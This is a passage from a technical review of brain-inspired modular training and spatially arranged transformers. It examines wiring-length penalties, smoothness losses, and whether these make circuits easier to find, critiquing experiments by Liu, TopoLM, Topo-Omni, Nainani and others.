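The entry *M*ᵢⱼ tells us how strongly residual dimension *i* of one token matches dimension *j* of another. The value and output matrices combine in the same way into a matrix *N*, which tells us how strongly a head copies dimension *i* of one token into dimension *j* of another. The penalty for a head would then be

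∑ (|*M*ᵢⱼ| + |*N*ᵢⱼ|) *D*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

This total stays the same under any rescaling or rotation inside the head, and the head dimensions no longer need positions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) gives a practical reason to prefer invariant quantities. Some methods save memory by discarding tokens whose keys point in similar directions, and such a method can discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function.

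But the combined penalty doesn't measure the wiring of the actual weights. If a query dimension reads ten residual dimensions and its key dimension reads another ten, the head has 20 connections, but *M* has 100 nonzero entries. The penalty treats each entry as a separate wire, although all 100 pairs are connected through the same query-key link. An entry of *M* can also be zero because the contributions of two head dimensions cancel, so a sparse *M* doesn't guarantee sparse weights.

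The computation is larger but manageable. With 4,096 residual dimensions and 32 heads, each head's *M* has about 16.8 million entries, 16 times as many as that head's query and key matrices combined. Computing *M* and *N* for all the heads takes about as many multiplications as passing 2,048 tokens through the layer's four attention matrices. This is a small part of a training step that processes a million tokens.

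Rotary encoding is harder to handle because its rotation comes between the query and key matrices, so *M* is different for every distance between tokens. One solution is to penalize the largest value that each rotary pair can contribute to *M*ᵢⱼ at any rotation. This value is the length of the two-dimensional vector formed by the pair's query weights for dimension *i*, times the length of the one formed by its key weights for dimension *j*. The rotations and scalings that Tran and colleagues allow don't change this product. *N* needs no adjustment because rotary encoding doesn't affect the values.

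## What did the experiment on a small transformer show?

Liu and colleagues tried BIMT on a transformer with two blocks, 32 residual dimensions, one attention head per layer and no LayerNorm. If its MLPs have the usual four neurons per residual dimension, the model has about 25,000 weights. The 70-million-parameter Pythia, the smallest language model used to test graph-cut penalties, is about 2,800 times as large.

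The task is called in-context linear regression. The transformer sees one example, an input *x*₁ with its output *y*₁ = *wx*₁, followed by a new input *x*. It has to predict *y* = *wx*. The slope *w* changes from one sequence to the next, so training can't store it in the weights, and the transformer has to work it out from the example each time it runs. The correct answer is

*y* = (*y*₁ / *x*₁) *x*

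If *x*₁ is 2 and *y*₁ is 1, for instance, the slope is 0.5, and the answer for *x* = 3 is 1.5.

Akyürek and colleagues studied a harder version in 2022, with several numbers in each input and several examples in each sequence. Liu and colleagues used one of each to keep the task as simple as possible. Each token is a pair of numbers instead of a word. The last token is (0, *x*), and the correct output there is (*y*, 0).

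The task takes three numbers and outputs one, much like the formulas that BIMT had already handled in plain networks, but here the numbers start in separate tokens. The residual stream of the last token initially holds only *x*, so attention has to bring in information from the other two. In one possible route, the first block brings *x*₁ to the token that holds *y*₁ and computes the slope there, and the second block carries the slope to the last token and multiplies it by *x*. Liu and colleagues don't establish which route their transformer takes.

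They trained it with Adam for 40,000 steps and raised λ every 10,000 steps, from 0.001 to 0.01, 0.1 and then 0.3. They used *A* = 2 and *y*∗ = 0.5. They swapped neurons every 200 steps, about 200 times in all, and each time tried to move the 30 highest-scoring neurons in a row. In the residual stream, that is all but two of the dimensions.

### Which numbers lie between 1 and 3?

The paper describes its data in two incompatible ways. In the main text, *w* is a random number between 1 and 3, and *x* is a random number between −1 and 1. A footnote adds that drawing *w* from between −1 and 1 would cause a singularity, a point where the correct formula divides by zero. In the appendix's description of the same experiment, *x*₁ and *x* lie between 1 and 3, which keeps *x*₁ away from zero.

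The appendix is almost certainly right. The formula divides by *x*₁, so it breaks down when *x*₁ is close to zero, whatever the slope is. A slope of zero is harmless, since *y*₁ and the answer are then both zero. If the ranges in the main text were correct, the main experiment would include the singularity it is supposed to avoid. The results also fit the appendix, since predictions were good throughout the main experiment but poor near *x*₁ = 0 in a variant with inputs between −1 and 1.

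Most likely, the main text swaps the two ranges, in which case *w* lies between −1 and 1, although the appendix doesn't give a range for *w*. The journal version by Liu and colleagues repeats the main text's ranges. Anyone rerunning the experiment can check the notebook for this task in KindXiaoming's code repository, *Brain-inspired Modular Training (BIMT)*. Either way, *wx* runs from −3 to 3, so the size of the errors is easy to interpret.

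### Errors and modularity

The preprint compares only two results, a mean squared error of 0.00018 with BIMT and 0.000072 without it. The journal version adds a network trained with plain L1, modularity scores, and averages over five random seeds:

| Training | Mean squared error | Typical error | Modularity *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.000078 ± 0.000018 | 0.009 | 0.085 ± 0.014 |
| L1 | 0.000072 ± 0.000010 | 0.008 | 0.083 ± 0.010 |
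| BIMT | 0.00018 ± 0.00004 | 0.013 | 0.161 ± 0.013 |

BIMT raised the mean squared error to 2.3 times its unpenalized value. That increase is well outside the spread between seeds, but the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was still only about 0.013.

Some of the extra error may have been avoidable, because λ was at its highest for the last 10,000 steps, whereas training on the formulas ended with a weaker penalty. A short final stage with a weak penalty would show how much of the error comes from weights that are too small and how much from missing connections.

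BIMT also nearly doubled the modularity score, while L1 left it unchanged. In most of the plain networks, L1 alone had produced a large part of the increase. The transformer therefore appears to be one of the better cases for the length term and the swaps.

The score is still low. It is the lowest of any BIMT network in the paper, and the formula networks trained without any penalty scored between 0.145 and 0.207. These comparisons are loose because *Q* depends on the size and shape of the graph. For a transformer, the result could depend on whether each residual dimension counts as one node or as a separate node at every stage. Liu and colleagues say only that they used Newman's method, a standard way of finding groups, from a common software package. A low score is also unsurprising for this task because its single answer depends on all three inputs, which leaves no independent parts to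 separate.

### The drawing and the hidden slope

Liu and colleagues drew the connections of the trained transformer and found the graph extremely sparse. They write that the drawing makes it immediately clear which neurons are useful. They made these judgments by eye and didn't count the connections that remain. Their drawings include every weight as a line whose thickness depends on the weight's size relative to the largest weight in the same layer, so the weak ones are too thin to see.

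The drawing covers only the last block and leaves out what attention brings in from earlier tokens. The input shown is (0, *x*), which doesn't determine *y*, so the two numbers that define the slope must arrive by a path that isn't drawn.

Liu and colleagues then looked for the slope, *w*, inside the network. Akyürek and colleagues had found that a transformer's internal values encode *w* linearly, meaning that a weighted sum of many values recovers it, but this doesn't show which neurons matter. In the BIMT transformer, the search could be limited to the few residual dimensions that were still active. At one stage of the last block, several of these were correlated with *w*, but none determined it alone. Two pairs were more informative. Dimensions 8 and 9 together carried information about *w* nonlinearly, as did dimensions 11 and 19. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, since a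 weighted sum of all the active dimensions might still recover *w*.

A neuron's number is its position in the row, so dimensions 8 and 9 are next to each other, while 11 and 19 are a quarter of the sheet apart. No trainable weight joins two residual dimensions, so two dimensions move closer only if they connect to the same neurons or to neurons that are close together.

Finding information about the slope *w* in a pair of dimensions doesn't prove that the network computed *w*. A network that had only moved its inputs to the last token could produce the same kind of result. Suppose one dimension copied *y*₁ and another copied *x*₁. With *w* between −1 and 1 and *x*₁ between 1 and 3, *y*₁ has a correlation of 0.96 with *w* but doesn't determine it. The two copies together determine *w* exactly, because *w* is *y*₁ divided by *x*₁, which is a nonlinear function of the two.

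A simple test of whether dimensions 8 and 9 hold only the slope or copies of the inputs would be to compare the examples (*x*₁ = 1, *y*₁ = 0.5) and (*x*₁ = 2, *y*₁ = 1), which have the same slope. The dimensions should take the same values in both cases if they hold only the slope, but not if they hold copies of the inputs. A further test would replace their values with those from a sequence with a different slope and check whether the prediction changes to match. Liu and colleagues report neither test for the transformer, although they did remove whole modules from their modular-addition network to see what it lost.

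### Inputs close to zero

In the variant, *x*₁ and *x* lie between −1 and 1, and everything else stays the same. The trained transformer predicted well when *x*₁ was far from zero and badly when it was close to zero.

We would expect this from the formula. If *x*₁ is 0.01, then *y*₁ = 0.004 means a slope of 0.4 and *y*₁ = 0.008 means a slope of 0.8, so the network has to react strongly to a difference of 0.004. If *x*₁ is 2, the same difference in *y*₁ changes the slope by only 0.002. About a tenth of the sequences in the variant have an *x*₁ within 0.1 of zero.

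In this run, dimensions 9, 13 and 23 were correlated with the slope, and again none of them determined it alone. When Liu and colleagues plotted the slope against dimensions 9 and 23, the plane split into four regions, with abrupt changes at the boundaries, which they take as further evidence of the singularity. Dimension 9 also appeared in the main experiment, but that means little because dimension numbers don't correspond between runs.

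The variant would be more useful with an unpenalized transformer for comparison. Any network made of smooth functions struggles near a singularity, so the poor predictions can't be attributed to BIMT. The penalty could plausibly make them worse, though, because a steep response usually requires large weights, which the penalty discourages.

### How much of the result is due to distance?

The L1 baseline can help separate the effect of distance from the effect of having fewer connections only if L1 removed about as many connections from the transformer as BIMT did, and there are signs that it didn't. L1 changed neither the error nor the modularity score by more than the spread between seeds, whereas BIMT changed both. The published tables don't give the strength of the L1 penalty or the number of weights that remained.

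If Liu and colleagues produced this baseline by setting *A* to 0 and keeping the same λ, the L1 penalty was 0.5 per unit of weight, while the BIMT penalty averaged about 1.17. BIMT would then have pushed weights towards zero 2.3 times as hard on average, and its higher modularity could come partly from greater sparsity.

A fairer baseline would raise the L1 penalty until the network matched BIMT in either the number of remaining weights or the error, and then swap neurons to shorten the connections. A stricter control would keep the lengths but shuffle them among the connections in each matrix. The penalties would be as uneven as before but wouldn't correspond to any layout, so any advantage BIMT still had over this control would have to come from the geometry.

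Unlike the small regression problem, the transformer experiment also has no run with the length term but no swaps, or with swaps but no length term. The journal version says that further studies need to carefully disentangle sparsity from modularity. These controls should take little computing time, since each example runs on a single laptop processor, usually in minutes and at most in hours, according to the repository.

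Other questions would need a different model or task. The transformer had one head per layer, so the experiment didn't test placing several heads or swapping them. Only two blocks shared the residual stream, so the position of each dimension was subject to few competing demands. The model also had no normalization, so we don't know how the penalty works when normalization creates rescaling loopholes. And because the model learned only one skill, the experiment couldn't test whether removing one group of neurons would delete one ability and spare another.

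This task is much simpler than modeling language, which requires storing a great deal of information about words and facts. The transformer had to store only a procedure for dividing and multiplying, and its data had no noise, so one example was enough to determine the slope exactly. Liu and colleagues ask whether fine-tuning a large language model with BIMT could make it easier to interpret, but they leave this to future work. They also note that drawings of the connections are useful only for small networks.

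### Has anyone repeated it on a larger transformer?

As of October 2026, searches had found no later experiments with a distance-weighted penalty on a transformer's weights. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because such an experiment could exist under another name or as a minor part of a paper about something else.

The closest follow-ups use recurrent networks. *Growing Brains* (2023) applies BIMT to a network with 400 hidden neurons on a 20 × 20 grid and trains it on 20 simple cognitive tasks. These tasks share subtasks that groups of neurons can specialize in, whereas the regression task had no such subtasks. Zhang and colleagues also tested their wiring cost only on recurrent networks.

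*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) compares recurrent networks whose penalties use the real positions of neurons with others whose neurons sit on an artificial grid. It includes a plain L1 baseline. Some versions start from weights based on biological data, and others start from the same weights shuffled so that they no longer match the neurons' positions. A transformer study could use this design to test whether a particular layout matters or any layout would do.

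Most work on spatially arranged transformers has used other methods. Binhuraib and colleagues restrict which units can connect, and *TopoLM* (2024) adds a spatial smoothness loss to a language model. Neither penalizes each weight according to its length.

The nearest later result comes from the abstract of a talk, *The transformer may be the universal cortical microcircuit* (Shah, 2026). Shah trained vision transformers under a framework called TDANN, which rewards neighbouring units for responding alike. He reports that the trained models have short wiring between and within layers and still perform well on their tasks. Earlier work had found that optimizing convolutional networks for efficient wiring slightly reduced their performance. The abstract presents short wiring as an outcome of the training and doesn't mention a penalty on weights. If the result holds up, it would suggest that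 a transformer can have short wiring without losing much performance, but it wouldn't show whether penalizing the length of each connection is a good way to shorten the wiring.

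## What have other spatially arranged transformers shown?

Researchers have built spatially arranged transformers far larger than the one Liu and colleagues trained, including language models with about 125 million parameters and a fine-tuned model with about 3 billion. They train neighbouring units to be similar or limit which units can connect. They don't penalise connections for their length, although they often present spatial training as a way to reduce wiring. Most of this work aims to model the brain, where nearby neurons tend to respond to similar things.

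### Rewarding neighbours for responding alike

The language model in *TopoLM* has 12 blocks, each with 16 attention heads, and a residual stream of 784 dimensions. Each of the 24 attention and MLP layers outputs 784 numbers per token, which the model adds to the residual stream. Each layer's outputs have positions on their own 28 × 28 grid. The MLP neurons and the dimensions inside the attention heads have no positions.

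For each grid, training compares two lists that cover the same pairs of units. The list *r* holds the correlation between the two units' activities over a batch of text, and the list *d* holds the inverse of the distance between them. The spatial smoothness loss of the grid is

*SL* = ½(1 − corr(*r*, *d*))

where corr is the ordinary correlation coefficient. The loss is 0 if similarity rises in a straight line with inverse distance, 0.5 if similarity has nothing to do with distance, and 1 if the relationship is exactly reversed. The whole model then minimizes

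loss = prediction loss + 2.5 ∑ *SL*

A grid of 784 units has 306,936 pairs. To save computation, each training step uses only five randomly chosen neighbourhoods per grid. Each neighbourhood extends 5 grid steps from its centre in every direction, and the five contain at most 36,300 pairs in total. Two units more than 10 steps apart never share a neighbourhood, so their similarity doesn't affect the loss.

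Adding the spatial term raised the model's validation loss from 2.966 to 3.075, so the typical probability of the correct next token was about 10% lower. The score on BLiMP, a test of grammar, fell from 0.76 to 0.71. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that required further training, the score rose from 0.65 to 0.68. *TopoLM* describes the drop in performance as virtually nil, which seems to understate the first two results. Weights below 2.5 on the spatial term produced too little spatial organization, and weights above 2.5 interfered with the language task.

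Each grid has its own random arrangement of the 784 units. When all the grids shared one arrangement, the model lowered the spatial loss by passing the same pattern of activity from layer to layer instead of learning a new map each time. Random arrangements prevent this, but they make little sense as wiring. Passing a pattern straight forward requires only vertical connections, the shortest kind, whereas random arrangements put a residual dimension's place on one grid an average of about 19 steps from its place on the next, counting steps along rows and columns. A wiring-length penalty would not include these distances unless it also penalized moves between blocks.

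### Similar neighbours can have long connections

*TopoLM* describes smoothness as an efficiently computable proxy for wiring length. This is plausible for a brain, where neurons that respond alike often connect to the same cells and many connections run between neighbours in the same area. But in a transformer, trainable weights only connect one stage to another, never two outputs of the same layer, and the smoothness loss is computed separately for each grid.

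A small example shows how the two measures can give different results. Two rows each have four units, at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. In each row, two units carry a signal *a* and two carry an unrelated signal *b*. Each unit in the second row copies a different unit in the first, with a weight of 1, and only the sideways length of each connection counts.

| First row | Second row | Wiring length | Smoothness loss of each row |
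|---|---|---|---|
| *a, a, b, b* | *a, a, b, b* | 0 | 0.15 |
| *a, a, b, b* | *b, b, a, a* | 8 | 0.15 |
| *a, b, a, b* | *a, b, a, b* | 0 | 0.78 |

The first two networks have equally smooth rows, but in the second network every signal has to cross to the other side. The third network has the shortest possible wiring but a high smoothness loss, because its neighbouring neurons carry unrelated signals.

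The smoothness loss also doesn't directly make a network sparser. The loss contains no weights, and a correlation stays the same if one unit's activity doubles, so the loss doesn't push unnecessary connections towards zero, however long they are.

A smoothness loss encourages neighbouring neurons to partly duplicate each other, whereas a wiring-length penalty discourages duplication. Suppose a ReLU neuron has one incoming and one outgoing connection, both 1 unit long, and the product of their weights has to be 1. The lowest wiring length is 2, with both weights at 1. If two identical neurons replace it, each needs a product of only 0.5, but their lowest combined wiring length is 2.83.

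### Limiting which units can connect

Binhuraib and colleagues changed the attention mechanism itself in their Topoformer. They arranged the queries, keys, values and attention outputs on square grids, and replaced the usual formula with

softmax(*QMK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V W*local

Here *M* is a fixed matrix of zeros and ones that adds up nearby query dimensions before multiplying by the key dimensions. In a head with three dimensions, for example, the first key dimension might multiply *q*₁ + *q*₂, the second *q*₂ + *q*₃, and the third *q*₁ + *q*₃. Neighbouring key dimensions then multiply overlapping sums, which encourages them to respond similarly. Liu and colleagues' penalty would not apply to *M*, since it has no trainable weights.

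*W*local is the attention output matrix without any connections beyond a set radius. This is the closest design here to a wiring constraint, because it puts a hard limit on the length of some trained connections. But it doesn't penalize length within the radius, and the query, key and value matrices can still read from any residual dimension.

Positions also affect what this model computes. Swapping two query dimensions usually changes which queries *M* adds together, even if their key dimensions move with them, so BIMT's swaps would no longer preserve the model's output.

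Binhuraib and colleagues first tried the design on a one-layer model with 400 dimensions that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy was 83% without spatial constraints, 81% with query pooling alone, and 75% with both query pooling and local output weights. The drop from 81% to 75% may not come from locality alone, because the two spatial models also used different radius settings and batch sizes, and the local weights started out all positive and ten times their usual size, which encouraged smoother maps. In a separate comparison, larger query pools lowered accuracy, while the radius of the output connections had no measurable effect.

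They then trained a 16-layer version of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Its average GLUE score was 75.3, compared with 76.9 for a control with one head per layer and 78.1 for a control with several. Nearly half of the total drop therefore came from using a single head. The rest came from the spatial constraints and was modest, although the score on one task, judging how similar two sentences are, fell from 82.1 to 75.1.

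Limiting connections can make neighbouring units similar without a smoothness loss. *TopoLM* compares the two designs using Moran's *I*, which measures how similar neighbouring units are, from −1 to 1. For the units' preference between verbs and nouns, the score was 0.66 in the Topoformer, 0.48 in the model with the smoothness loss, and 0.11 in that model's control. The comparison is rough because the Topoformer had different training data, few of its units had a statistically significant preference, and query pooling probably accounts for part of its score.

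*Beyond topography* (Truong and Hasson, 2026) describes an older result that supports the same conclusion. Penalizing weights in proportion to distance in small, fully connected networks led adjacent units to respond to similar inputs. Short wiring can thus produce similar neighbours, but the example with two rows shows that neighbours can be similar without short wiring.

### Giving neighbours similar weights

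In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) applied a spatial loss to the weights instead of the responses. In their language models, they arranged the neurons of each MLP on a sheet as close to square as possible. For each residual dimension, the weights with which the neurons read it form a map, with one weight at each neuron's position.

The method blurs each map by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again. It then rewards similarity between the map and its blurred copy:

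loss = prediction loss − τ × average similarity

Similarity here means cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern, whatever their overall size. The constant τ sets the strength of the reward. Blurring removes sharp differences between neighbours, so a map can resemble its blurred copy only if neighbouring neurons have similar weights for that dimension.

Deb and colleagues trained GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, and the similarly sized NanoGPT this way, and compared several values of τ. On BLiMP, the spatial versions of GPT-Neo scored about as well as the ordinary version, and the spatial versions of NanoGPT came close to the ordinary NanoGPT. In an image transformer, Deb and colleagues applied the loss to the second MLP matrix, which gives positions to the MLP's outputs instead of its neurons.

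A loss on weights can favour very long wiring. The similarity is perfect if a map is completely uniform, which means the residual dimension connects equally strongly to every neuron on the sheet, near and far. A wiring-length penalty would instead favour confining those connections to a small patch.

Truong and Hasson compared two losses in convolutional image networks, one rewarding similar incoming weights and the other rewarding similar responses. In their smaller networks, they placed 121 units from the layer before the output on an 11 × 11 grid and applied each loss only to immediate neighbours. Rewarding similar incoming weights placed units with similar responses closer together than rewarding similar responses did. In one case, rewarding similar responses led to highly saturated connectivity over the entire grid. These networks weren't transformers, but the result fits the argument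 that responses can be smooth even when connections are not local.

They also point out that losses limited to a neighbourhood don't prevent separate clusters with the same function from forming, whereas losses that compare all pairs of units discourage this. In *TopoLM*, which samples neighbourhoods, two clusters with the same function at opposite edges of a grid incur no extra loss. If both need the same inputs, at least one will probably need long connections.

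Deb and colleagues ran two tests of how many weights a network needs. When they set the smallest weights to zero, the spatial models lost less performance than ordinary ones. They also shrank the sheets in GPT-Neo, which removed 80% of the weights in the spatial layers and reduced the model from 125.6 million parameters to 102.3 million. Performance fell only slightly, especially in the models with the smoothest sheets. We would expect this if neighbouring neurons are near-copies of one another. Deb and colleagues link this efficiency to the brain's economy of wire, but they counted weights and did not measure wiring length.

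### One sheet for a whole model

All the designs so far give each layer a separate map. Topo-Omni, by AlKhamissi and colleagues, joins the maps of a whole model into one sheet. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an existing model that processes video, sound and text and has 32 layers for vision, 32 for sound and 36 for language. After each layer, a square matrix *W* projects the residual dimensions onto that layer's part of the sheet, and the pseudo-inverse of *W* projects them back. Consecutive layers lie next to each other, so distance on the sheet also reflects depth. *W* starts close to the identity, which gives every dimension its own place and barely disturbs the trained model.

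The spatial loss is nearly the same as in *TopoLM*. It has a weight of 20 and uses 100 sampled neighbourhoods per training step. A neighbourhood can cross a boundary, such as the one between the vision and language parts, so the loss also encourages similar responses there. AlKhamissi and colleagues computed the prediction loss on 4,364 videos with captions that the original model had written, which encouraged the new model to keep its old abilities.

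On OmniBench, a test that combines images, sound and text, accuracy was 43.78% for the spatial model, 43.70% for a version fine-tuned without the spatial loss, and 43.35% for the original. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The projection may explain why the loss hurt performance so little. If *W* is invertible, projecting back undoes it exactly, so *W* can make the sheet smoother without changing what the model computes. Suppose two neighbouring dimensions carry unrelated signals *a* and *b* of equal strength. A projection could place *a* + 0.5*b* at one spot and 0.5*a* + *b* at the other. The signals at the two spots would have a correlation of 0.8, and the inverse would still recover *a* and *b* exactly.

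This projection improves smoothness without changing the model's function, but it needs longer wiring than the identity it replaced. The identity needs one vertical connection for each of the two dimensions. The mixture also needs two sideways connections, and mapping back needs more.

Fine-tuning can also change the model's own weights, so the smooth sheet may not come only from the projection. Training only *W* would show how much smoothness the projection can produce by itself. The good test results are weaker evidence than they would be for a model trained from scratch, because the original model had already learned its abilities without any spatial constraint. AlKhamissi and colleagues list the small number of videos and the dependence on the original model's captions among their study's limitations.

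### Has anyone measured the wiring?

One abstract that preceded Shah's 2026 talk reports measurements of wiring length. In *Topographic Vision Transformers*, Shah and Yamins (2025) trained an image transformer, with a smoothness loss on its attention layers, to recognize different views of the same picture. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs, did not fall.

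Wiring between layers and wiring within layers were both shorter with the spatial loss, and the reduction was greater in later layers than in early ones. This is the best evidence so far that rewarding similar neighbours can shorten a transformer's wiring, although the abstract's text doesn't state how large the reductions were.

Shah and Yamins calculated the length within layers by weighting the distance on the sheet between each pair of units by attention, rather than by summing over trained weights. The strength of attention changes with every image, so a shorter length means that information travels less far across the sheet when the model processes an image. Liu and colleagues' penalty depends only on the weights, so it wouldn't reflect this change.

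The length between layers is closer to what a wiring-length penalty acts on. But the order of an ordinary transformer's units is arbitrary, so a fair comparison would require first rearranging them to make its wiring as short as possible. The abstract doesn't report such a comparison.

For the other models, researchers assumed that wiring would be shorter or cited it as motivation. Binhuraib and colleagues measured how correlation falls with distance, which is again a measure of smoothness. In most of these models, the wiring length of a trained matrix isn't even defined yet, because at least one end of every trained connection has no position:

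| Model | Units with positions | Trained matrices with positions at both ends |
|---|---|---|
| *TopoLM* | attention and MLP outputs | none |
| Topoformer (Binhuraib and colleagues) | queries, keys, values, attention outputs | attention output matrix |
| Language models of Deb and colleagues | MLP neurons | none |
| Topo-Omni (AlKhamissi and colleagues) | mixtures of residual dimensions | none |

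A researcher could fill in the missing positions without training a new model, because Topo-Omni and the Qwen model it came from are both public. They could merge the projections into the neighbouring matrices where the normalization allows it, keep the sheet positions fixed, and use an assignment algorithm to find the best places for the MLP neurons and head dimensions. The original Qwen model would need the same treatment, along with a good order for its residual dimensions. If smoothness is a reliable proxy for wiring length, Topo-Omni's connections should then be shorter on average than the original's.

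## Do shorter connections make a network easier to understand or take apart?

Researchers hope that short wiring will make a network's diagram simpler, its circuits easier to find, and its parts easier to remove without side effects. A network can have one of these properties without the others. The network that Liu and colleagues trained to output *x*₁², *x*₁² + *x*₂² and *x*₁² + *x*₂² + *x*₃² is easy to read because one neuron computes each square, but deleting the neuron for *x*₁² would spoil all three outputs. The wiring-length penalty encourages this sharing, since computing the same square three times would take more connections.

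### Do neurons with the same job sit together?

Liu and colleagues mostly judged their drawings by eye. *Growing Brains* instead measures how much the activity of each hidden neuron in a recurrent network varies in each of 20 tasks, then groups neurons with similar profiles. After training with BIMT, only about 100 of the 400 neurons still mattered, most of them near the middle of the grid.

The study then counted isolated neurons, those with no member of their own group among their eight neighbours on the grid. It compared this count with the counts from 10,000 random rearrangements of the important neurons. The BIMT network had significantly fewer isolated neurons than its rearranged copies, and its groups were more compact. Networks trained with plain L1 or no penalty did not differ from their rearranged copies.

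The order of neurons in an L1 network is arbitrary, so neurons with similar functions needn't be near one another, however specialized they are. Earlier studies found groups of neurons with similar functions in ordinary recurrent networks trained on such tasks. A fairer comparison would reorder the L1 network's neurons with swaps before counting. The experiment shows that BIMT places neurons with similar functions near one another, which makes the groups easier to see, but it doesn't show that the neurons are more specialized.

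BIMT also gave lower error than L1 for the same number of active neurons when the neurons sat on a square grid. The two methods were about equal when the neurons sat in a line or when the network had to learn 84 harder tasks.

### Finding circuits in a digit classifier

Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether BIMT helps an automatic search for circuits. The study used plain networks that classified handwritten digits, trained in the five ways that Liu and colleagues had compared on their small regression problem.

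One search looked for neurons that detect circles, using pairs of 3s and 8s and pairs of 5s and 6s. A 3 and an 8 have similar shapes, but only the 8 has closed loops. The search ran the network on both images, copied one neuron's activity from the run on the 8 into the run on the 3, and measured how close the output came to the output for the 8. It repeated this for every neuron and kept those in each layer that brought the output closest as the circuit. A second search looked for neurons that detect straight lines, using pairs such as 9 and 4.

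Nainani scored each circuit by the distance between its logits (the ten raw output scores, one for each possible digit) and those of the whole network, so a smaller distance is better.

| Training | Distance, circles | Distance, lines | Connections in the circle circuit | Search time, circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 13.7% | 95.4 s |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 4.5% | 94.3 s |
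| L1 and swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 3.7% | 94.8 s |
| L1 and length term | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 1.8% | 94.3 s |
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 1.4% | 93.8 s |

BIMT scores best on both tasks, but for lines its range overlaps heavily with that of L1. The ranges come from repeatedly drawing 500 images for the same trained network, so they don't include differences between training runs. Comparing L1 with and without swaps gives a rough estimate of those differences. Swaps don't change what an L1 network computes, so the two scores should be nearly the same, but they differ by 0.39 for circles and by 0.31 in the opposite direction for lines. BIMT's advantage over L1 is 1.07 for circles, which is clearly larger than these gaps, and a negligible 0.05 for lines.

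The distance also depends on the size of the logits. If one network's logits are a fifth as large as another's, both choose the same digits, but the first network's distances are a fifth as large. A penalty that shrinks weights could therefore reduce the distance without making the circuit any better. This matters most for the comparison with the unpenalized network, whose distance for circles is seven times that of BIMT. Nainani doesn't report how large the logits were.

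Knowing the training loss would help settle this. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps falling as the logits get larger once the answers are right, so an unpenalized network's logits tend to grow. Liu and colleagues trained their digit network on squared error, and Nainani followed their settings. If the targets were 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, perfect outputs for a 3 and an 8 would be only about 1.4 apart, and even a score of 1.27 would be poor. Dividing each distance by the distance between the whole network's outputs for the two images would remove the problem.

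Accuracy doesn't depend on the scale, and it differs little between the two circuits. On 3s and 8s, the circle circuit from BIMT was right 97.04% of the time and the one from L1 96.08%, but the BIMT circuit used about a third as many connections. Most of that reduction appears with the length term alone, and Nainani attributes it partly to the whole network being sparser before the search began.

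Search times differed by less than 2% for circles and less than 3% for lines. Nainani attributes BIMT's small lead to a smaller search space, but the search tries every neuron in turn, and removing connections doesn't change the number of neurons. A search that skipped disconnected neurons might save much more time. Training the versions with swaps took considerably longer and needed almost 1.5 times as much memory.

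The search also may not have found circle detectors. A circuit that tells 3s from 8s could rely only on the left edge of the 8. Testing the same circuit on 0s and 9s would show whether it responds to closed loops in general. Nainani also worries that a very sparse network may have to use each remaining neuron for several unrelated features, which would make a small circuit harder to interpret.

### A causal test on vision transformers

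In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) ran a similar test on transformers. They trained 12-block models to recognize 100 kinds of object in photographs. Their spatial loss, adapted from *TopoNets*, penalizes differences between the weights of neighbouring units rather than the length of connections, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about wiring.

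For each of 20 kinds of object, researchers selected the 16 units in one layer that responded most strongly to it. They copied the activity of these units from an image of the object into the model's run on a different image and measured how much the model's scores changed. Copying these units changed the scores 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random units without the spatial loss, and 2.79 times as much at its strongest setting.

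They trained three models at each setting. Comparing the models' averages gives *p* = 0.082, so a difference this large could fairly easily arise by chance. They also report *p* < 0.0001 by treating the 60 object-model combinations as separate observations. But each model accounts for 20 of those combinations, so they provide little evidence about whether newly trained models would behave the same way.

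Ranka and colleagues call the 16 units a topographic cluster, although they chose the units by activity, not position. The units were on average 9.95 grid steps apart with the spatial loss and 10.60 without it, while random units would be 10.62 apart. Even with the spatial loss, the units were therefore spread over most of the sheet.

Duplication among units could explain the higher ratio. Similar weights make neighbouring units respond alike, so the 16 most active units may carry much the same signal. Copying them together would then have a larger effect. In line with this, the number of independent directions needed to describe 95% of the variation in the layer's activity fell from 167 to 142.

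Adding the loss didn't make individual units easier to interpret. Their selectivity for particular objects, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.234 without the loss and 0.236 with it. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

Ranka and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that describe a layer's activity as a combination of features from a long list. The autoencoders used 11% fewer features per token in the spatial models. However, the models' accuracy accounts for much of the variation in the feature count. The reported averages are also puzzling because they are above 1,100, although the autoencoders supposedly allowed only 32 active features at a time.

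### How far sparsity gets without distance

The strongest evidence for readable circuits in transformers comes from models whose neurons have no positions. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed at most about a quarter of the neurons to be active at once.

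They then tested the models on 20 simple choices between two continuations, such as closing quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it with every other node fixed at its average activity. A node is an MLP neuron, a head dimension, or a point where a layer reads or writes one residual dimension. At a given task loss, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections in a sparse model as in a dense model with the same overall prediction loss.

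The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One MLP neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model uses it. A reader can follow these steps without knowing where any neuron is placed.

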